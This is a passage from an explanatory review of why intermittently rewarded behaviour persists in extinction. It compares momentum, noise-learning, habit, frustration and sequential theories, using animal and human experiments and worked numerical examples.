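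1, 1, 1, 17, 1, 1, 17, 1, 1.

The varying button gave 1 point the last two times. The three earlier times it gave two 1s in a row, it next gave 1, 17 and 17 points, an average of 11.7. That is more than the 8 points from the other button, so the student chooses the varying button again.

The model fitted the data best when it compared the last four outcomes. If each outcome is either high or low, there are 16 sequences of four, so each one comes up only about six times in 100 training trials. With six past cases, the varying button looks better than 8 points only if it paid 17 in at least three of them. The chance of that is about 66%, close to the 68% of training choices in which students picked the varying button.

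The same rule makes behaviour persist in extinction. After four bad trials, the last four outcomes are all low. Students who always received 9 points have never seen this sequence, and they learn from the next trial that another low payoff follows it. Students with the varying payoff have already seen it about six times. On average, a 17 followed half the time, so the average payoff they remember after this sequence is 9. One more low payoff brings that average below 8, but it takes seven to bring it below 5 and 43 to bring it below 2. The effect should therefore be small when the other button gives 8 points and much larger when it gives 2.

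This simple arithmetic fits the middle condition less well. Varying payoffs should have done less harm when the other button paid 5 than when it paid 8, yet the overall drop was larger, at 16 percentage points compared with 12. With only 11 to 13 students in each group, that could be chance. Another model, which kept a running average of each button's payoffs, fitted the first experiment slightly better but predicted little difference between steady and varying payoffs in the second.

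Hochman and Erev suggest that slacking off was an attractive alternative for the tree planters, so intermittent rewards were a poor way to keep them working hard. In their example, a supervisor can reward only some of the quality checks that workers carry out. Intermittent rewards may work well if a check is quick, because skipping it saves little, but they are likely to backfire if the check is demanding.

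### Behavioural momentum theory

Hochman and Erev's account extends Nevin and Grace's earlier behavioural momentum theory. In that theory, response rate is like the velocity of a moving object, and resistance to disruption is like its mass. Response rate depends mainly on how reward is tied to responding, while resistance to disruption depends mainly on how much reward the animal receives in that situation, including any it gets without responding.

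The main evidence comes from multiple schedules, in which two signals alternate and each has its own schedule of reward. In an experiment that Nevin published in 1974, pigeons could earn about 60 food deliveries an hour during one signal and 20 during the other. When he gave them free food in the breaks between signals, pecking fell proportionally less during the 60-an-hour signal. As he increased the free food, the logarithm of pecking as a proportion of baseline fell about two-thirds as steeply during that signal as during the other. Pecking also fell proportionally less during the signal with more frequent food in experiments that fed pigeons beforehand or stopped the food altogether.

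An experiment by Nevin and colleagues in 1990 separated rate from resistance most clearly. Pigeons pecked the right-hand key in three situations, with these rewards per hour:

| Situation | Right key | Left key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Before any disruption, the birds pecked the right key fastest in C and slowest in A, where pecking the left key took up some of their time. But under disruption, their right-key pecking persisted about equally in A and C, and less in B. Persistence therefore followed the total amount of food, even though most of the food in A came from pecking the left key.

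Similar results with people make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to pigeons. Adults with intellectual disabilities sorted objects in two situations, one with additional rewards. When the experimenters turned on a television, sorting persisted more in the situation with additional rewards. College students gave similar results on a typing task, with a puzzle book as the distraction. The effect can also work against a therapist. In one case Nevin and Grace describe, rewarding a child for eating properly reduced how often he stole food. But when staff physically blocked the thefts, he kept trying to steal for much longer than he had before the rewards were added.

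The theory expresses persistence as a proportion of the response rate before disruption:

log(Bₓ / B₀) = −x / rᵃ

Here B₀ is the response rate before disruption, Bₓ is the rate during it, and *x* is the strength of the disruption. The rate of reward in the situation during training is *r*, and the exponent *a* sets how strongly persistence depends on *r*. The term rᵃ corresponds to mass, so a given disruption has less effect after training with a higher rate of reward.

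On its own, this equation predicts the opposite of the partial reinforcement extinction effect, because continuous reward gives the higher *r*. Nevin and Grace's solution is to count the change in the situation when the rewards disappear as a disruption in its own right, on top of the broken link between response and reward. An animal that has been eating every few seconds faces a much bigger change than one that was eating every few minutes. Psychologists call the loss of responding after such a change generalisation decrement. For extinction, the equation becomes

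log(Bₓ / B₀) = −x(c + dr) / rᵃ

Now *x* is the time spent in extinction, *c* is the effect of ending the link between response and reward, and *d* sets the effect of the change in the situation. A high rate of reward therefore strengthens the behaviour through *r*ᵃ, but it also makes the loss of reward more disruptive through *dr*.

Nevin and Grace set *c* at 1, fitted this model to the 1990 pigeon data and obtained *a* = 0.35 and *d* = 0.001. The table uses those values, base-10 logarithms and one unit of extinction time.

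| Rewards per hour in training | c + dr | rᵃ | Share of baseline remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.02 | 2.85 | 44% |
| 60 | 1.06 | 4.19 | 56% |
| 500 | 1.50 | 8.80 | 68% |
| 4,000 | 5.00 | 18.2 | 53% |

With 20 or 60 rewards an hour, the *dr* term has little effect and the richer schedule produces more persistence. After twice as long in extinction, responding would be at about 19% of baseline on the 20-reward schedule and 31% on the 60-reward schedule. Continuous reward can reach around 4,000 deliveries an hour if time spent eating is excluded. At that rate the *dr* term dominates, and responding falls faster than after 500 rewards an hour. The same equation therefore produces both more persistence after richer reward and a partial reinforcement extinction effect.

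With these values, persistence peaks at about 540 rewards an hour, and a schedule with fewer than about 45 an hour would produce *less* persistence than continuous reward at 4,000. Many intermittent schedules are that lean, so if animals on them persist longer than animals on continuous reward, the model needs different values or a different form. Nevin and Grace acknowledge that the pigeon data are a weak test, because they estimated four parameters from nine measurements covering only two overall rates of reward. They also note that the equation cannot be entirely correct. The shock of the missing rewards should wear off with time, and animals sometimes respond faster briefly when reward first stops, which the equation does not allow.

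The model can be tested against the general claim that intermittent reward makes behaviour more persistent, because its *dr* term applies only when the rewards stop. If something else disrupts the behaviour while rewards continue, such as a distraction or a full stomach, the model predicts more persistence under continuous reward than under intermittent reward. Nevin and Grace therefore advise therapists not to choose intermittent reward just because it slows extinction. A patient's new habits also have to withstand distractions and competition from older habits, and richer reward should help with both.

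### Objections to momentum theory

The central finding, that richer reward makes behaviour more persistent, may depend on the use of multiple schedules. Nevin accepts that when animals have only a single intermittent schedule, behaviour persists longer after leaner reward over the same range of reward rates. He added a term for the wider context of reward and argued that the model could then account for both patterns. *Resistance to extinction versus extinction as discrimination* offers a different explanation. Animals on multiple schedules practise telling the two signals apart, but not telling when food is available from when it isn't. An experiment that added this practice reversed the usual result, even with multiple schedules, which is a serious problem for momentum theory.

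A smaller experiment by Reiss and Bell (2016), in *Effect of a single free food presentation on extinction responding*, also contradicted momentum theory. They delivered food once during extinction, for three seconds, half a minute before the first signal appeared. The theory treats food outside the signalled situation as a disruption, as in Nevin's 1974 experiment, but here it made responding more persistent.

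Human results are mixed too. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes an experiment in which students clicked buttons for points in two situations, one of which offered larger rewards. After the points stopped, two of the three students who completed the experiment persisted longer in the situation with larger rewards.

Researchers have also applied momentum theory to relapse, the return of behaviour after extinction. Relapse can happen when an animal receives free rewards, when it moves to a different place, or when a replacement behaviour stops being rewarded (resurgence). Podlesnik and Shahan tested all three kinds in pigeons that had received extra free food during one of two signals. The birds' pecking returned more strongly during the signal that had come with extra food, as momentum theory predicts.

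Resurgence matters in treatment because therapists often teach a replacement for harmful behaviour, such as asking for attention instead of hitting. If the requests later go unanswered, the hitting may return. Shahan and Sweeney developed a momentum model of this process, which *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives in the adapted form

Bₜ / B₀ = 10^(−t(c + dr + pRₐ) / (r + Rₐ)^0.5)

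Here *t* is the time since the old behaviour last earned reward, Rₐ is the rate of reward for the replacement, and *p* sets how strongly that reward disrupts the old behaviour. In the denominator, Rₐ represents the replacement reward's lasting contribution to the old behaviour's strength. When the replacement stops earning reward, the disruptive term pRₐ disappears but the added strength remains.

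In an invented case, *r* and Rₐ are both 60 rewards an hour, *c* is 1, *d* is 0.001 and *p* is 0.05. After five sessions of treatment, the old behaviour is at about 1% of its original rate. If rewards for the replacement then stop, the old behaviour jumps to 26% in the sixth session. If treatment lasts 20 sessions first, the old behaviour returns to only about 1%. The model therefore predicts that longer treatment reduces resurgence.

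These predictions still guide clinical research. In *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026) analysed 24 data sets to compare four strategies: longer treatment, less frequent reward for the harmful behaviour before treatment, less frequent reward for its replacement during treatment, and all three combined.

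But Craig and Shahan argued in 2016 that the theory fails to account for how the rate of reward affects resurgence. In 2017 Shahan and Craig proposed an alternative, resurgence as choice, which does not use behavioural mass. It builds on the matching law, so the share of behaviour that goes to each option depends on its value relative to the others. An option's value is an average of its past rewards, weighted towards recent experience.

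A simplified example uses weights of 1 for the latest session, 1/2 for the one before, 1/3 for the one before that, and so on. An animal earns 60 rewards an hour from an old response for five sessions. For the next five, the old response earns nothing and a replacement earns 60 an hour. The old response then has a value of about 13 and the replacement about 47, so the old response gets 22% of the behaviour divided between the two. After one session in which neither earns reward, the values are about 11 and 29. The old response has lost value, but its share has risen to 28% because the replacement has lost a larger proportion of its value.

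The full model also allows the animal to do less of both as more time passes since the last reward. In this model, persistence depends on the alternatives, as Hochman and Erev found with their students. A long history of reward can keep a response going when the other options are poor, even if it has not made the response any stronger.

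## Why do simple reward-learning models predict the opposite, and what repairs them?

Most simple models of reward learning make the wrong prediction about extinction: they stop responding sooner after intermittent reward than after continuous reward. The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows why. It moves the estimate *V* a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new reward. In extinction every reward is 0, so with α = 0.1 each trial takes a tenth off *V*:

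V after n unrewarded trials = V at the start × 0.9ⁿ

After long training with continuous reward, *V* is 1. After training with reward on a random half of trials, it is about 0.5. If reward then stops and an animal gives up when *V* drops below 0.1, it lasts 22 trials after continuous reward but 16 after random reward.

A different learning rate or giving-up point would change these numbers, but if both animals shared it, the partially rewarded animal still could not persist longer. A lucky run of rewards at the end of training would not change this, because *V* can never rise above 1. Relative to its starting value, *V* falls equally fast in both animals, so the rule predicts no difference between them on that measure.

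Basic Q-learning, a standard method in machine learning, has the same problem. It keeps an estimate *Q* for each action in each situation and updates it by

Q ← Q + α(r + γ × best next Q − Q)

The extra term is the value of the best action available afterwards, discounted by a factor γ. If the trial ends with the action, this term is zero and the rule is the same as before. In longer tasks, suppose that intermittent reward has left every estimate half as large as it would be after continuous reward. During extinction *r* is 0, so for the same sequence of actions, every estimate remains half as large as it would be after continuous reward. A learner that chooses actions by their estimated value therefore has less reason to continue after intermittent reward.

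A model can avoid this result in two main ways. Its learning rate can fall when rewards are irregular, or something other than expected reward can keep the behaviour going.

### A learning rate that depends on noise

If a bathroom scale is accurate to 100 grams, a two-kilogram change is worth taking seriously. If its readings often jump by two kilograms, it is better to average many of them. The Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track a hidden quantity from imperfect measurements, applies this principle by giving each new observation less weight when the measurements are noisier. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses the filter to describe how an animal might track the average reward that follows a cue.

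The filter allows for two reasons why a reward might differ from the estimate. One is noise, which Piray and Daw call stochasticity: single rewards vary around an average that has not changed. The other is volatility, which means that the average itself moves over time. The filter also tracks how uncertain its own estimate is, and sets its learning rate by

learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

new w = (1 − learning rate) × (w + v)

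Here *w* is the uncertainty about the average, *v* is the volatility and *s* is the noise, all expressed as variances. Between trials the uncertainty grows by *v*, because the average may have moved. Each outcome then reduces it, and a noisy outcome reduces it less. After many trials the two changes balance and the learning rate settles at

learning rate = G / (G + s), where G = (v + √(v² + 4vs)) / 2

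Suppose that *v* is 0.01. A reward that is 1 or 0 with equal probability has a variance of 0.25. Continuous reward has no variance, but we can assign it a variance of 0.01 to represent small differences in how the animal perceives each pellet. The prediction error now affects the two animals differently.

| | Continuous reward | 50% reward |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Learning rate | 0.62 | 0.18 |
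| V at the start of extinction | 1 | 0.5 |
| V after one unrewarded trial | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| V after three unrewarded trials | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Trials until V is below 0.1 | 3 | 9 |

The model reproduces the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and the partially rewarded animal is ahead after a single trial. Real animals usually take far longer to stop responding than these simulated ones, but lowering the volatility, *v*, slows both learners. With *v* at 0.0001, the continuously rewarded learner takes 24 trials to stop and the partially rewarded one takes 81.

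This simple version works less well when rewards become even rarer. The variance of an all-or-nothing reward with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Rewards on 30% and 70% of trials therefore have the same variance, 0.21, and produce the same learning rate, about 0.20. With *v* at 0.01, *V* falls below 0.1 after six unrewarded trials following 30% reward and after nine following 70% reward. The slot-machine players instead kept betting for longer if they had won on only 30% of their bets. Noise can explain why uncertain and certain rewards have different effects, but not why persistence often keeps growing as rewards become rarer.

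### Telling noise from real change

The example assumes that the animal knows how much noise and volatility there is. In practice it has to estimate both from the rewards, which is difficult because both make rewards more variable. The order of the outcomes helps to separate them. Take these two invented sequences, each with four rewards in eight trials:

1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0

1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0

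In the upper sequence, neighbouring outcomes match in six of seven pairs, which suggests that the chance of reward changed halfway through. In the lower sequence, they match in two of seven, which could happen by luck if the chance of reward had stayed at one half. Statisticians call this similarity between neighbours autocorrelation, which volatility increases and noise reduces.

Piray and Daw built a model that estimates noise and volatility together. It tracks many guesses about the two and gives more weight to those that fit the outcomes better. When the model receives reward on a random half of trials, it attributes most of the irregularity to noise, lowers its learning rate and then learns more slowly in extinction. Earlier models that estimated only volatility wrongly treat the same irregularity as constant change, so they raise their learning rates and predict even faster extinction.

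The model also accounts for an experiment with apparently opposite results. Hall and Pearce trained rats with a tone that signalled a moderate shock, and later made the shock stronger. Rats that heard the tone a few times without a shock just before this change learned about the stronger shock much faster than the others. In Piray and Daw's simulation, these omissions after a long stable period are evidence that something has changed, so the learning rate rises. Missing outcomes can therefore speed up or slow down later learning, depending on their pattern.

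Experiments on rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning about rewards and threats, give some support to the idea that noise and volatility compete as explanations. An unexpected change in what followed a light normally made rats learn faster afterwards, but it made rats with the damage learn more slowly. If the damage had simply stopped the rats from responding to surprise, the effect would have disappeared rather than reversed. Piray and Daw suggest that these rats could no longer detect change and so attributed the surprise to noise.

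Much of the human research began with a 2007 experiment by Timothy Behrens and colleagues. People chose repeatedly between two options, first while the chances of reward stayed the same and then while they kept reversing. Their learning rates were higher during the reversals, which suggests that people adjust to volatility. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* found no significant such effect in an analysis based on the same design, perhaps because the stable part had 120 trials and the volatile part 170. The design also can't show whether people adjust to noise, because the variance of a win-or-lose reward depends entirely on its probability, so the experimenters could not vary the two separately.

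A test with continuous outcomes avoids this problem. Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, asked 223 people to catch bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird. The bird moved a little or a lot between trials, which was the volatility, and wind blew the bags slightly or far off course, which was the noise. Players set the position of a bucket before each drop, so the experimenters could measure a learning rate directly, as the fraction of the distance towards the last bag that the player moved the bucket. With the variances in this game, the formula above gives these ideal learning rates:

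| | Little wind | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Bird moves little | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Bird moves a lot | 0.79 | 0.57 |

On average, people raised their learning rates when the bird moved more and lowered them when the wind was stronger. They generally updated more than was ideal, especially when the bird moved little. But about 30% of players raised their learning rates when the wind was stronger, and 35% lowered them when the bird moved more.

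Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, found the same average pattern in 2,532 further players. They also tested 723 people with all-or-nothing outcomes, which are closer to intermittent reward. In one task, people guessed which side of a beach a sea lion had left treasure on. The sea lion sometimes changed sides, and waves sometimes moved the treasure. People again seemed to learn more slowly when there was more noise. This evidence is less direct because the experimenters had to infer the learning rates by fitting a model that already distinguished noise from volatility.

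The results in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) are less favourable. The 70 participants learned faster when volatility was high, but noise had no overall effect on their learning rates. When volatility was low, more noise made them learn faster. Intermittent reward creates this combination of low volatility and high noise before extinction, so people who respond this way should give up sooner after intermittent reward.

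These experiments measured how people track changing outcomes, but rewards never stopped altogether. A more direct test would measure each person's response to noise, then how long that person persists once rewards stop. If the explanation is right, people who mistake noise for change should show a reversed partial reinforcement extinction effect.

### Separate strengths for reward and non-reward

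Another possible repair keeps the learning rate fixed and replaces *V* with two quantities. In *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024) propose that rewarded responses strengthen an excitatory association, while unrewarded responses strengthen a separate inhibitory one. The tendency to respond depends mainly on the difference between the two. Each association approaches a maximum in ever smaller steps, so an animal that has often gone unrewarded has less inhibition left to acquire in extinction.

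They tested this with pigeons that pecked a key while one of four coloured rectangles was on a screen. Two colours came with reward on every trial and two with reward on a quarter of trials. For one of the partially rewarded colours, the key was missing on all unrewarded trials, so the birds could not peck without reward and should not have acquired inhibition. The effect appeared only with the other partially rewarded colour, for which the key was always present.

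This result fits their model, but a learner that tracks how reliably pecks bring food would behave the same way. Whenever the birds could peck on a trial with the missing-key colour, reward was available, so pecking itself was continuously rewarded.

The model also does poorly on the more demanding measure of persistence. Suppose that excitation is at its maximum of 1, inhibition is 0 after continuous reward and 0.5 after partial reward, and each unrewarded peck adds a tenth of the inhibition still possible. The first unrewarded peck lowers the tendency to respond from 1 to 0.9 in the continuously rewarded bird and from 0.5 to 0.45 in the partially rewarded bird. The partially rewarded bird pecks less often, so it loses a smaller share of its responding per trial, but it never overtakes the other. Without further assumptions, the model produces the effect only as a proportion of earlier responding,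 which is how Seitz and colleagues measured it. They also acknowledge that with enough training, inhibition in the model would abolish responding on a partial schedule even while rewards continued, which does not happen in animals.

Their review also implies that any explanation based on noise must include a separate estimate of noise for each cue. In 1999 Robert Rescorla found slower extinction for partially rewarded cues than for consistently rewarded ones, even when the same pigeons experienced both in mixed order, and several experiments with rats have since had the same result. Such designs sometimes reverse the effect, but a single estimate of noise for the whole session could not produce Rescorla's result.

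### Habits that depend on repetition

Behaviour might also persist because it has become a habit that no longer depends on expected reward. Psychologists test for habits by making the reward unattractive. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the procedure. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then give it pellets away from the lever and inject a drug that makes it sick, so it comes to avoid the pellets. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing brings pellets it now dislikes. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat presses less than rats that still like the pellets, and a habit if it presses just as much.

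Interval schedules usually produce habits more readily than ratio schedules. The usual explanation is that reward on an interval schedule depends only weakly on how fast the animal responds, so an animal on a ratio schedule has much better evidence that its responding controls the food. Long practice may have a similar effect, because an animal that always responds at the same rate has little chance to learn what happens when the rate changes.

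This explanation is incomplete. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) trained rats on interval schedules that made a reward available every 15 or 90 seconds on average. After equal time in training, pressing was habitual on the richer schedule and goal-directed on the leaner one, but the rats on the richer schedule had also received about three times as many rewards. When the experimenters changed the length of training so that the rats on the leaner schedule received more rewards, pressing was goal-directed in both groups.

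Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, offer a model in which habits grow through repetition alone. Every action has a habit strength *H*. Each time the learner acts, *H* changes by

chosen action: H ← H + h(1 − H)

other actions: H ← H − hH

where *h* is a small learning rate. Reward appears nowhere in these equations, although it affects *H* indirectly by influencing what the learner chooses. A separate, goal-directed part of the model learns which outcomes follow each action and how valuable they are. The model relies more on habit when outcomes depend little on what it does, and this is how it reproduces the difference between interval and ratio schedules.

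Technology Networks' *Training the Brain to Form Good Habits Through Repetition* describes a simulation of this model with two levers, only one of which could give a reward. When the reward moved to the other lever, simulated rats with little training switched to that lever. Those with extensive training stayed with the old lever, even though it no longer gave rewards.

Repetition could produce a partial reinforcement extinction effect because intermittent reward often takes more responses to earn. Suppose two rats each earn 100 pellets, *h* is 0.005 and, for simplicity, the tendency to press is the average of *H* and *V*.

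| | Every press pays | One press in four pays |
|---|---|---|
| Presses in training | 100 | 400 |
| H at the end of training | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| V at the end of training | 1 | 0.25 |
| Tendency to press before extinction | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Tendency once V reaches 0, if H has not changed | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The rat on the intermittent schedule starts lower but ends with twice the tendency to press. This may explain part of the persistence on slot machines, where people on the 30% schedule had placed far more bets before the wins stopped.

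This explanation fails if both rats have pressed the same number of times, say 100, because they would then have the same habit strength. In Hochman and Erev's experiment, students with varying payoffs chose the button less often in training than those with steady payoffs, so they should have formed a weaker habit. They still chose it slightly more often in extinction.

Habits also seem to form more readily when reward is predictable. In experiments that Bouton describes, a 30-second tone told rats when pressing could earn food. One group could earn at least one pellet during every tone, while the other earned food during only half of the tones. Both groups received the same total number of pellets. Later, after the pellets had become unattractive, the rats that had earned food in every tone kept pressing, but those with uncertain reward pressed less. Bouton proposes that animals stop paying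 attention to an action once its result becomes predictable. However, when the appearance of the lever replaced the tone as the signal, both groups formed habits.

This is a serious problem for habit as a general explanation of the partial reinforcement extinction effect. If habits caused persistence after intermittent reward, the uncertain group should have formed the stronger habit, but with the tone it formed no detectable habit.

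### Separating habit from slow value learning

The sickness test cannot show whether habits depend on repetition or on values learned from past rewards. A model that stores only *V* for each action, without any record of which food produced it, also predicts that pressing will continue after the pellets become unattractive. *V* still reflects the pellets received in training, and the test provides no new ones to change it. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes this as a rival account of habit, in which people and animals rely on stored values without considering what they want now.

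The two accounts make different predictions when a learner repeats an unrewarded action, because *V* falls towards zero while *H* grows. A small α would make *V* fall more slowly, but it could not make the action stronger. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) designed two tasks that varied how often people made a response independently of its value. More frequent responses produced stronger habits in a later test. This kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit, so the two may be different things.

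*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reaches a similar conclusion from computational models of people learning sequences of actions. The modelling supported the idea that habits can form through repetition alone and grow stronger with the number of repetitions. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* points out that Thorndike had proposed such a process alongside his Law of Effect. Under his law of exercise, people tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward.

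Repetition therefore probably contributes to behaviour independently of value, but these experiments did not test whether it makes intermittently rewarded behaviour last longer in extinction. The order of rewarded and unrewarded trials can also change how long animals persist, even when the number of rewards is the same, and value-free habit does not account for this. If two animals make the same responses equally often, they end training with the same *H*, even if only one received its rewards after runs of failure. A fixed-noise Kalman filter is sensitive to how recent each reward was, but it gives no extra weight to a reward that follows a failure.

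## Do learners persist because they were rewarded for carrying on?

The American psychologists Abram Amsel and E. J. Capaldi each built a theory around rewards that follow a failure. An animal on intermittent reward often tries again after an unrewarded attempt and succeeds, so it can learn to keep going under conditions much like those of extinction. An animal on continuous reward never gets that chance. Amsel proposed that the animal learns to keep going when it expects frustration, whereas Capaldi proposed that it learns to keep going when it remembers recent failure.

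### Amsel's frustration theory

*Precis of Frustration Theory* (Amsel, 1994) defines frustration as the temporary state an animal enters when it expects a reward for a response and doesn't get it. Amsel explains the partial reinforcement extinction effect in four stages. Suppose a rat runs down an alley to a goal box that contains food on a random half of trials.

1. The first rewards make the rat expect food whenever it is in the alley.
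2. Once this expectation is strong enough, an empty goal box causes frustration. Through Pavlovian conditioning, the alley then starts to evoke anticipatory frustration, before the rat has reached the box.
3. Anticipatory frustration prompts responses that compete with running, so the rat runs more slowly and less regularly.
4. The rat sometimes keeps running anyway and finds food. After enough of these trials, anticipatory frustration becomes a cue for running.

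When the food stops for good, a rat that found food on only some runs has already learned to run while it anticipates frustration. A rat that always found food hasn't learned this, so the new frustration drives it away from the goal.

Amsel's theory also explains a result that is hard to explain with simple value learning. According to *Resistance to Extinction*, rats trained with continuous reward stop sooner if the rewards were large. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule they should persist longer, because larger rewards produce a higher *V*, which should take longer to fall. Amsel's theory accounts for the result because larger rewards create a stronger expectation, and therefore more frustration when the rewards stop.

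Amsel allows that a rat may instead remain in the conflict of the third stage, or may learn to avoid the goal when it anticipates frustration. If it learns to avoid the goal, intermittent reward makes it give up *sooner*. This makes the theory hard to refute unless it can predict which rats will reach the fourth stage.

### The double runway

The theory required evidence that a missing reward has an effect of its own on an animal. In *The Origin of the "Frustration Effect"*, Amsel recalls that he and Jacqueline Roussel used two runways in a row for their 1952 experiment, with the goal box of the first also serving as the start of the second.

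Allen's *The Role of Length of Blocking Interval, Magnitude of Incentive* describes an experiment in which rats ran down two runways in a row, each ending in a goal box. The rats first had 84 trials, three a day, with food in both boxes. Over the next 36 trials, the first box was empty half the time. On those trials the experimenters kept the rats in it for 5, 10 or 30 seconds, depending on the group, before opening the second runway. The rats ran down the second runway faster after an empty box than after food. The length of the wait made no reliable difference.

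One objection was that food had slowed the rats by making them less hungry. Allan Wagner tested this in 1959 with rats that had never found food in the first box. These rats ran more slowly than rats that had learned to expect food there and found none, although neither group had just eaten.

Bower (1962), in *The Influence of Graded Reductions in Reward and Prior Frustrating Events*, varied how far the reward in the first box fell short of what rats were used to. Ten rats used to eight pellets ran the second runway 26% faster than usual when they found none, and the increase was smaller when they found one, four or six. Finding 12 or 16 pellets slowed them down. The graded speed-up appeared again in 16 rats used to four pellets.

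These results fit Amsel's theory, but Bower pointed out that they do not require frustration. If the expectation of food excites a rat, and eating ends the excitement, then excitement left over from an empty box could speed up its next run. Allen found in 1974 that rats can speed up even when no reward is missing. He never put food in the middle box, but shut rats in it on some trials. In two experiments with ten rats each, they ran faster after a four-second delay than after none. The effect may also not extend to every species or task. Ryan (1960), in *Motivational Properties of Nonreward*, found no typical frustration effect in 68 children who pulled two levers in succession.

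The double-runway experiment supports only the second stage of the theory. Animals ran faster after finding an empty box, but this does not show that they learn to treat anticipated frustration as a cue to continue. Amsel himself regarded the experiment as a small but necessary step.

### Capaldi's sequential theory

Capaldi's theory explains persistence through memory and does not require an emotional state. It assumes that a rat starting a trial remembers the outcome of the last one, and that this memory can act as a cue, just as the colour of the alley can. If the rat remembers an unrewarded trial, runs anyway and finds food, that memory becomes a cue for running. During extinction no trial is rewarded, so the memory keeps recurring and prompting the rat to run. A rat that was rewarded on every training trial never had this memory while running, so it has not learned to run in response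 to it.

Rats as young as eleven days old can use their memory of the last outcome in this way. Amsel describes experiments in which food was available on odd-numbered trials and missing on even-numbered ones. Pups of that age learned to approach quickly on the odd trials and slowly on the even ones when trials were eight seconds apart, but not when they were 30 to 60 seconds apart.

Capaldi's theory makes the order of trials important. The table shows two invented training sessions, each with food on three of six trials.

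| Trial | Order A: outcome | Order A: memory at the start | Order B: outcome | Order B: memory at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No food | None | Food | None |
| 2 | No food | 1 failure | Food | Food |
| 3 | No food | 2 failures | Food | Food |
| 4 | Food | 3 failures | No food | Food |
| 5 | Food | Food | No food | 1 failure |
| 6 | Food | Food | No food | 2 failures |

Suppose that extinction begins straight after the sixth trial. In order A, the rat received a reward on the fourth trial for running while it remembered three failures in a row. During extinction it soon has the same memory, and similar ones of two or four failures, so it should keep running. In order B, no reward ever followed a failure, so the rat has learned only that running after a failure brings nothing. The sequential theory therefore predicts more persistence after order A.

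Frustration theory predicts no gain in persistence from either order. In order A, the failures came before the rat had any reason to expect food, so they could not frustrate it. In order B, the failures could frustrate the rat, but no food followed them, so it could not learn to keep running when frustrated.

If the same session is repeated over many days, frustration theory does predict persistence, about equally for both orders. The alley comes to evoke anticipatory frustration on every trial, including the rewarded ones, so both rats learn to run while they feel it. Sequential theory still predicts more persistence after order A, as long as the rat in order B does not start each day remembering the previous day's failures.

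Runway experiments in the 1960s generally found that such differences in order matter, which favours Capaldi. In a more direct test in 1963, Capaldi, Hart and Stanley gave rats extra food outside the runway, between trials. Rats that got it after an unrewarded trial and before a rewarded one gave up sooner once rewards stopped than rats that got it at other times. The extra food should have replaced the memory of failure just before the next reward. There is less reason to think it would have changed how much frustration the rats had learned to anticipate in the runway.

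### Streaks of failure

The number of failures in a row before a reward should also matter. In order A, one reward follows a streak of three failures. Strict alternation between failure and reward gives three rewards after a failure in each session, but each follows only one failure. In extinction the streak of failures keeps growing, and a memory of five failures is more like a memory of three than a memory of one.

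A small calculation shows how these two influences trade off. Suppose that each reward after a streak adds a fifth of the strength that the cue can still gain, and that the cue loses 10% of its effect for every failure beyond the trained length. After five failures in extinction, the strength of the cue to run is

(1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.9^(5 − m)

where *n* is the number of times that reward followed a streak and *m* is the length of that streak.

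| Training | Alternation (m = 1) | Order A (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 20 sessions | 0.66 | 0.80 |

After brief training, alternating reward and failure produces more persistence than longer streaks of failure do, because it gives more rewards after failure. After long training, the cues from both schedules are close to full strength, and the longer streaks produce more persistence because they prepare learners better for extinction, when rewards stop.

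Amsel describes a 1976 experiment that fits the prediction about long streaks. McCuller, Wong and Amsel trained rats to press a lever on fixed-ratio schedules, gradually raising the number of presses required for each reward. The rats then went through extinction in a runway, with one trial a day. The higher their final press requirement had been, the longer they kept running. The difference remained in a later test, after a two-month break, further lever training with the same ratio for every rat, and rewarded runway trials.

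Both theories can explain this result. A rat that must press many times for each reward builds up a memory of many unrewarded presses, but it may also be more frustrated before each reward. The experiment also changed the amount of effort required, which other research has linked to persistence.

### Few trials and long gaps

The theories' predictions differ more clearly for very short training. Amsel's four stages take time, because the rat must learn to expect food, then to anticipate frustration, and then to run in spite of it. In Capaldi's theory, a single reward after a failure is enough to start building persistence. Capaldi and Hart reported in 1962 that partial reward could increase persistence after only a few trials. This result is hard to explain with frustration theory, although a large reward might speed up the early stages.

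Long gaps between trials at first seem harder to explain with Capaldi's theory than with frustration theory. In the 1950s Weinstock found the partial reinforcement extinction effect in rats that ran only once a day. In 1969 Rashotte and Surridge left three days between training trials, and the persistence that rats gained from partial reward survived a long break and a block of continuously rewarded trials. A simple after-effect of the last trial is unlikely to last three days, but anticipatory frustration doesn't have to last, because the alley evokes it again whenever the rat returns.

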